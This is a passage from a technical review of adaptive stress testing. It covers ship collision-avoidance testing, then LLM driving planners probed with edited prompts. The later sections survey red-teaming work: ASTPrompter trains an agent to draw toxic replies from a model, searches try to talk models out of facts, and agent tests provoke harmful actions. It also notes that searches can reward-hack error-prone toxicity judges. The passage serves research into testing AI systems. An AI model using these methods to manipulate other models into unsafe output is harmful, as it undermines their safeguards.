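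Vatle and colleagues compared access to the full state with no access, using tests of the ferry milliAmpere 2. An agent that saw all the vessels' positions and chose the disturbances directly caused 4,493 failures in 50,000 runs. One that saw no state and chose only seeds caused 4,035, about 10% fewer. Because the agents also took different types of action, the experiment doesn't isolate the value of seeing the state.

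### New encounters and a new version of the system

Sitorus and colleagues say that their policy generalizes across encounters, but they scored it on the same 100 traffic cases they trained it on. At about six decisions per run, 10 million decisions is about 1.7 million runs, or 17,000 per case. The results show that one policy can learn many encounters, including head-on, crossing and overtaking ones, but not how well it would handle a new one. The results also include no test with random waypoints, so it is unclear how much of the 67% came from learning.

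Training one recurrent policy for another 4 million decisions raised its score from 68% to 70%, a gain of two cases, which is within the usual variation between training runs.

Next, they replaced the avoidance system with a version that turns left instead of right. The policy's score fell from 68% to 19%. They then trained the policy for another 10 million decisions, choosing one of the two versions at random for each run, and reported a score of 55% with either version.

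Much of the drop came from the agent, which had learned to exploit right turns, so a developer who used the original policy to compare the two versions might have wrongly concluded that turning left was far safer. A fair comparison needs an agent trained on both versions, or a separate search for each. Retraining took as many decisions as the original training, and the experiment included no policy trained from scratch for comparison, so it doesn't show that starting from the old policy saved time.

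This mixed training would have been a good test of memory, but Sitorus and colleagues tried only the recurrent policy here. The agent can't tell which version it faces until the own ship starts to avoid something, and an agent with memory could use that information for the rest of the run.

Developers can also use failures to improve the system under test. *Falsification-Driven Reinforcement Learning for Maritime Motion Planning* (2025) combines falsification with reinforcement learning for a ship's own motion planner.

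### One policy or a search for each encounter

A tree search must start from scratch for each encounter, and it returns only one run. Lytskjold and Mengshoel (2023), in *Speeding up Adaptive Stress Testing*, used 9,000 simulations per search, all from one starting position in a very simple two-ship simulator. Ordinary tree search found a collision in 71 of 200 searches, and a version guided by neural networks did so in 78 of 200. This difference could easily be due to chance.

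Their version also fixes the opening of the run step by step, so it can save the simulator's state and continue from there. In a more detailed ferry simulator, this cut the time for 440 simulations from 413 to 227 seconds. However, a poor early choice becomes permanent. Without the neural networks, the version that fixes openings found collisions in only 59 of 200 searches in the simple simulator. Li and colleagues also relied on saved states in their search of Hong Kong traffic, but many co-simulation components would not allow states to be saved.

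A trained policy needs no saved states and can be tried on a new encounter in a single run. But training the policy in the ship study took about 17,000 runs per case, nearly twice as many as one of these tree searches used. The simulators are too different to compare the required computation directly, but training a policy is mainly worthwhile if it also works on encounters that weren't in its training.

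Either approach can fail to find a collision because none is possible. In one of the 100 traffic cases, all three algorithms failed because one target ship was too far away to intercept the own ship and the other was too slow. In another case, the own ship was much faster than both target ships, and neither form of PPO caused a collision. SAC had the lowest average score, but it caused one by sending a target ship out at a wide angle and then turning it sharply.

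## Language models that plan

A language model can also drive a car. At each step, a program turns the sensor readings into a written description and sends it to the model as a prompt, then extracts a command such as "decelerate" from the reply. Chakraborty, Pohovey and colleagues (2025) applied adaptive stress testing to such planners in *Characterizing the Robustness of Black-Box LLM Planners Under Perturbed Observations*. The testing agent edits the prompt and earns a reward when the replies become inconsistent or unsafe.

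The main task is driving on a simulated four-lane motorway. The prompt gives the position, speed, acceleration and lane of the car and its five nearest neighbours, and may include three examples of earlier decisions. The model chooses whether to move left, move right, carry on, accelerate or brake. The searches covered versions of Llama 3.2, Dolphin 3.0 and Qwen 3 with three to eight billion parameters, which were small by 2025 standards.

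### Editing a single moment

The search freezes the simulation at one moment. A state of the MDP is a list of prompt settings, and the testing agent has nine actions. It can tell the model to drive conservatively or aggressively, remove any of the four kinds of sensor reading, remove the examples, add noise to the numbers, or shuffle the order of the details. As in the obstacle-layout search by Elimelech and colleagues, each step edits the test instead of advancing time. The search therefore can't find a crash that builds up over several decisions.

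For each new list of settings, the program asks the model for five replies and gives them an "undesirability" score. One version of the score is the entropy of the chosen actions, which is 0 if all five replies agree, about 0.42 if they split three to two, and 1 if all five differ. A second version also measures disagreement but rises faster. The third is the negative of the average reward that the driving simulator gives for the chosen actions, so it is high when they lead to a crash. The testing agent's reward for an edit is the change in this score, so the rewards in a run add up to the score of the final prompt. The reward has no likelihood term, though Chakraborty and colleagues suggest penalizing the removal of sensors that rarely fail.

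The transition function in this MDP is explicit, because the settings that follow from each edit can be written down. The language model, which affects the reward, is the only part that exists solely as code to run. The state space is also small, with 240 possible lists of settings that keep at least one kind of sensor reading. The testing agent can reach these lists by 12,232 different sequences of edits. The published figure of 17,320 includes sequences that remove all four kinds of reading. The program stores the model's replies for each list, so reaching the same list by a different sequence requires no new calls to the model.

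Checking all 240 lists for 20 motorway scenes takes 24,000 replies. Chakraborty and colleagues put the cost at about $95 with a commercial model in September 2025, or less than $5 per scene. An exhaustive check is affordable here, but each additional yes-or-no edit doubles the number of lists, so ten more would raise the cost to nearly $5,000 per scene.

### Did the tree search help?

They used Monte Carlo tree search and compared a full search of nearly all the settings with two smaller searches of about 60 each. The "deep" search could make up to seven edits and the "shallow" one up to five. The table shows the share of visited settings in which the five replies contained at least three different actions, with entropy as the score.

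| Model | Full search | Deep search | Shallow search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 61% | 64% | 61% |
| Dolphin | 53% | 54% | 51% |
| Qwen | 24% | 18% | 27% |
| Average | 46% | 45% | 47% |

Chakraborty and colleagues conclude that the smaller searches are efficient because they give similar results to the full one. But the full search covers nearly everything, so 60 settings picked at random would also give roughly its 46%. A search that steered towards inconsistent replies should have scored higher. The experiment has no random baseline, and by this measure the tree search shows no advantage over random selection.

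The smaller searches also missed some settings in which the model consistently chose a different action. These may matter more than the inconsistent ones, because a model that accelerates into the car ahead five times out of five has an entropy of zero. A model that sometimes brakes and sometimes changes lane can have high entropy even if both actions are safe. In one scene, with another car merging close by, Qwen varied between braking and moving left.

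A further test suggests that inconsistency is a poor proxy for danger. Chakraborty and colleagues let Qwen drive for ten episodes with prompt settings that the searches had rated good or bad. Settings chosen for high or low entropy did not clearly affect how well it drove. Settings chosen by the simulator's reward caused some crashes, but not consistently.

The method was also tested with Qwen on a robot crossing a crowd and on a simulated moon landing in random wind. In the crowd, many edits led the model to steer away from its goal, head towards people or exceed the speed limit. In one landing scene, removing the lander's position consistently led to poor rewards.

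None of these tests compares the language model with a conventional planner under the same disturbances. *Alpha* (2026) makes this comparison for a robot arm, using a fixed list of faults instead of a search. Over 75 matched pairs of runs, a scripted planner succeeded in 64% and a language model in 44%. The whole difference came from the 15 pairs in which the fault corrupted the planner's output. In the other 60, both planners succeeded in the same 33 and failed in the rest, so those failures are not evidence of a weakness specific to language models.

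Stronger language models are still sensitive to wording, whereas a conventional solver gives the same plan whatever the objects and actions are called. *Adversarially Attacking Symbolic Vocabulary Vulnerabilities In LLM Planners* (2026) automatically searches for new names for the objects and actions in a planning problem, and finds names that make even strong language-model planners fail.

### Replies that change from run to run

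A language model usually draws each word at random from a probability distribution, so the same prompt can produce different replies. In adaptive stress testing, the action should determine everything random, but the testing agent's edits don't control this randomness. Storing the five replies makes the search repeatable, but they are still a small random sample.

Searching over many small samples exaggerates the worst result. Suppose a model gives a dangerous reply 20% of the time under all 240 lists of settings. The chance that at least four of five replies are dangerous is 0.67%, so on average 1.6 of the 240 lists will appear to produce dangerous replies at least 80% of the time. A tester can correct this by asking for fresh replies under the settings that looked worst. *ProbeAgent* (2026), a tool for diagnosing failures of language-model agents, builds new tasks that preserve the suspected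 cause of a failure and checks whether the same agent repeats the mistake.

Testers who run a model on their own computer can instead fix the random seed and make it part of the action, as the ACAS X tests did. They can also calculate the probability of any given reply. *There are Levels to It* (2025), which treats attempts to provoke a chatbot as an MDP, writes the transition probability as the product of the model's probabilities for each successive token (a word or part of one). The transition function is then explicit in the sense that a program can evaluate it for any given reply, although no program could list all the possible replies. Testers cannot calculate these probabilities if a commercial service returns only text.

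### Likely text that draws toxic replies

Unlike the motorway search, *ASTPrompter* (Hardy, Liu and colleagues, 2024) has a disturbance model. The system under test is a language model. The state is the text so far, which begins with a harmless Reddit comment. The action is a passage written by a second language model, the testing agent. The system under test then continues the text, and the exchange runs for three turns.

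The reward has three terms:

- a score for how unsafe the reply is, from a classifier called Llama Guard 3
- the same kind of score for the passage and the reply together
- a weight *γ* times the average log-probability per token of the passage, according to the system under test.

The last term serves as the disturbance model. During training, the testing agent writes two passages at each point, gets a reply to each, and becomes more likely to write the kind of passage that received more reward.

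The table gives results against Llama 3.1 with eight billion parameters, from a single training run. Log-perplexity is the negative of the average log-probability per token, so a lower value means the text is more likely.

| Source of the passages | Log-perplexity | Replies rated unsafe | Whole exchanges rated unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained testing agent | 3.67 | 39.0% | 57.1% |
| Model trained on examples of toxic prompts | 3.53 | 7.4% | 19.0% |
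| AdvPrompter, an earlier automatic attack | 4.42 | 5.7% | 13.0% |
| Prompts written by people to provoke a chatbot | 4.28 | 3.0% | 2.7% |
| Untrained model | 3.07 | 2.6% | 2.0% |

Hardy and colleagues report a success rate about five times that of the best baseline and passages 2.1 times as likely, but the two figures use different baselines. The success rate is compared with that of the model trained on toxic examples, whose passages were slightly more likely than the testing agent's. The factor of 2.1 is relative to AdvPrompter and applies to each token, so a 20-token passage from the testing agent would be about three million times as likely as one of the same length from AdvPrompter.

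The second term of the reward can also increase when the testing agent itself writes toxic text. Hardy and colleagues included this term to catch passages and replies that are harmless separately but toxic together. But the trained agent often introduced profanity or sexual content, and the results depended much more on the agent than on the system under test. When they trained agents from four different models and tested each against all four, the replies to the Mistral agent had an average unsafe score of 0.66 to 0.76 for every model, while the average for the TinyLlama agent never exceeded 0.07. The replies may largely have continued the tone of the passage.

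This experiment used models that hadn't been trained as assistants, so the rates don't apply to chatbots. The failures can still help developers, since training the older model GPT-2 to avoid such text roughly halved the average unsafe score of its replies in two tests.

### What the likelihood of a prompt means

A language model's probability for a passage measures how well the passage fits the model's training text, not how often users write it. In the table, the prompts that people wrote are about 3.4 times less likely per token than the untrained model's own text. Some of that gap may arise because those people were trying to provoke a chatbot, but Hardy and colleagues also sampled the untrained model's text in a way that favours likely words.

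Averaging over tokens also hides differences in total probability. A passage of ten tokens and one of twenty can have the same average log-probability of −3, so the reward is the same for both, although their total probabilities are e⁻³⁰ and e⁻⁶⁰. Using the total would restore the usual meaning of likelihood but favour short passages. Neither version accounts for paraphrase. If users can phrase the same request in thousands of ways, each wording is rare even if the request is common. Estimating how often a failure will occur in use requires records of what users write, grouped by meaning.

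### Judges that make mistakes

A simulator can detect a crash by comparing positions, but deciding whether a reply is toxic requires a judge, which is usually another model. *Explore, Establish, Exploit* (2023) reports classifiers that were right on 76% of toxic sentences and more than 99% of non-toxic ones. The tested model produced toxic text less than 1% of the time. If 100 of 10,000 sentences were toxic, such a classifier would correctly flag 76 of them and could wrongly flag up to 99 non-toxic ones.

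A search makes these errors worse because it looks for whatever the judge scores highly. In *Curiosity-driven Red-teaming for Large Language Models* (2024), the judge gave a toxicity probability of 0.987 to a polite reply about whether cats can be friends with people. A testing agent could learn to produce such replies repeatedly, which would be another case of reward hacking. Hardy and colleagues used Llama Guard both to train the agent and to measure its success, so their results can't reveal such errors. A second judge, or people reading a sample of the failures, could find them.

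### Returning to an earlier point

A conversation is much easier to restore than the hidden state of the ACAS X program. The model's replies are part of the text, so a tester can return to the fifth turn by resending the first five turns unchanged. This doesn't require a seed, although the next reply may differ. If the service keeps no other memory of the user, the text is the complete state.

The tester can also decide how much of its earlier conversations the model can access. In *Benchmarking Factual Robustness of LLMs via Multi-conversation Persuasion* (2026), each attempt to talk a model out of a fact starts a new conversation, while the testing program keeps a record of all the earlier attempts.

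*Value Probes* (2026) uses the ability to return to any turn in an explicit MDP. The state is the conversation so far, together with the instructions and the behaviour to look for. The action is the next user message, the transition is the model's random reply, and the reward is a judge's score from 0 to 1. The value of a conversation under the best choice of messages is

*V*\*(*s*) = *r*(*s*) + *γ* max over *u* of E[*V*\*(*s*′)],

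where *u* is the next message, E averages over the possible replies, and *γ* is the discount factor. The search uses estimates of this value to decide which branches of the conversation to continue. Because the formula averages over replies, it favours messages that draw the behaviour often over those that drew it once by luck. But it also adds up the scores from every turn, so several mildly bad replies can outscore one seriously bad one.

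### Agents that use tools

Many language models can now act as agents that edit files, send messages and run programs. To return such an agent to an earlier state, a search must restore the files as well as the conversation. *DeltaBox* (2026) saves and restores an agent's whole sandbox, the isolated computer environment it works in, within milliseconds. *Planarian* (2026) also manages saved states, so that a search can try different actions without the effects of one interfering with another.

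Studies from 2026 often describe tool use as an MDP or partially observable MDP, but the agent under test chooses the actions. In *Beyond Function Calling* (2026), tool failures and outdated documentation change the transition probabilities. *AgentRobustBench* (2026) also disturbs what the agent reads and which tools it can choose. Both papers use the MDP to define benchmarks, and neither trains an adversary to choose the disturbances step by step.

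Other methods also use tree search, but they differ in what each node represents. *COMPASS* (2026) searches over the successive states of an agent that looks up information, and a language model estimates the value of each step so that the search doesn't have to simulate the rest of the run. This is close to the aircraft search. In *ProbeLLM* (2026), each node is a complete test question, so the tree organises variations on a test rather than the steps of a run.

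In *Safety Testing LLM Agents at Scale*, Feng, Lin and colleagues (2026) test agents without a formal MDP search. Each of their 1,600 cases has a safety violation to provoke, a starting state that a script rebuilds for every run, and a program that checks for the violation. A control agent adapts its messages to what the agent under test does, and in some tests it also alters the results that tools return. When it could do both, it provoked the violation in 93.9% of cases on average. The checking program inspects the files and tool calls, not the agent's own account, so it can tell whether the agent deleted a file or only said it would. But a language model writes the checking programs, and a mistake in one will recur in every run that uses it.

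In *When Benign Inputs Lead to Severe Harms*, Jones, Zhang and colleagues (2026) explain that reinforcement learning is difficult here because runs are expensive and harmful behaviour is hard to judge reliably without inviting reward hacking. They instead have a language model revise ordinary instructions after seeing what the agent did. With Claude 4.5 Haiku, this produced harmful behaviour from up to 72.5% of the initial instructions for operating-system tasks. People then verified 117 of the successful instructions. The instructions must remain realistic and harmless, a requirement that serves some of the purpose of a likelihood term without assigning probabilities.

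Testers could also avoid building a software environment by having a language model simulate one. *EnvSimBench* (2026) tested this on 400 samples from 167 environments. Models were almost perfect when an action left the state unchanged, but their accuracy fell sharply when several variables had to change at once, such as both account balances after a money transfer. A testing agent in such an environment might find a "failure" caused only by the simulator updating the state incorrectly.
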